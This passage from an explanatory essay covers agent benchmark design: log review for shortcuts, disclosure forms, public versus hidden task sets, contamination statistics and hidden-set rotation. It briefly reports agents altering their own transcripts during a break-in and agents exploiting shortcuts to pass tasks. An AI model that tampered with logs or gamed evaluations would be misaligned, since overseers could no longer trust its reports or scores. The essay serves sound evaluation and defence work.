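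Reviewing logs works even if nobody has foreseen the method of cheating. CAISI uses several language models as reviewers and gives them the intended solution, which made them better at spotting shortcuts. Publishing the solutions would help other reviewers too, but they could then end up in training data, so CAISI suggests sharing them only on request. Angulo and colleagues note that agents had altered some of the transcripts in the July break-in at Hugging Face, so a benchmark should also store its logs where the agent cannot alter them.

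Someone also has to report what the review found. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents, including evaluation papers and model releases, and none of the documents addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the study's finer percentages are uncertain. The proposed disclosure form has an "unknown" option, which is often the only honest answer for a closed model's training data.

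### Choosing between public and hidden tasks

If all the tasks are public, any laboratory can rerun the test and look for mistakes. This is how outsiders found the successful runs that WebArena's rules had rejected. A hidden benchmark could have the same faults for years without anyone outside noticing. But developers can tune their agents to public tasks, even without meaning to cheat, by fixing whatever fails until the score goes up.

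A benchmark can hide only the answers to its tasks, or the instructions as well. AssistantBench hides the answers to its test tasks and scores the answers that developers submit. This is cheap and works with any agent, but developers can read the tasks and solve them by hand. It also does not suit tasks that change a website, such as placing an order, because a submitted answer does not show that the agent made the change. For those tasks, the organiser would have to run the agent on her own replicas and keep the instructions secret too. She would then pay for the runs or charge for them, and a commercial model's provider would still receive every instruction and page description. Each run would therefore expose the hidden set a little, unless the provider agreed not to keep the data.

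A mixed design has a public set for development and a hidden set for reported results. *Every benchmark is broken*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests this for benchmarks whose developers worry about contamination, with ARC-AGI as its example. The essay also recommends that conference reviewers inspect benchmark data directly, which they could do with the public set. That would not reveal errors in the hidden set, so a few independent auditors should inspect it under a confidentiality agreement.

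The public and hidden task sets have to be comparable, so the organiser could write all the tasks first and then assign them at random. Keeping all tasks from one template in the same set would prevent a developer from preparing for a hidden task by practising on a public one that differs only in the product's name.

Suppose there are 400 public and 200 hidden tasks, and an agent solves 78% of the public and 64% of the hidden ones. If the tasks are independent, the 14-point gap has a 95% margin of about 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A gap of 5 points would be inconclusive. An older model, trained before the public set appeared, can help separate familiarity from difficulty. With $p$ for the success rate, the excess gap is

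$$g = (p_{\text{new, public}} - p_{\text{new, hidden}}) - (p_{\text{old, public}} - p_{\text{old, hidden}})$$

If the old model solves 50% of the public tasks and 47% of the hidden ones, $g$ is 14 − 3 = 11 points. The public score therefore overstates how well the agent handles new tasks. This does not prove cheating, since honest development on the public set would also produce a gap.

Repeated submissions can also inflate the hidden score. If a developer submits 20 versions of an agent that each solve 60% of tasks on average, and their results are independent, the best will score about 66.5% on 200 hidden tasks by luck alone. The organiser could limit the number of submissions and require developers to name the version that counts before they see its score.

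She would also have to renew the hidden set as its tasks become known. Replacing the whole set each year would give the best protection but break the comparison with earlier results. If she replaced a third each year, readers could compare two consecutive years on the tasks that stayed. She could publish the retired third with its answers and logs, so that outsiders could check the old scores after a year's delay.
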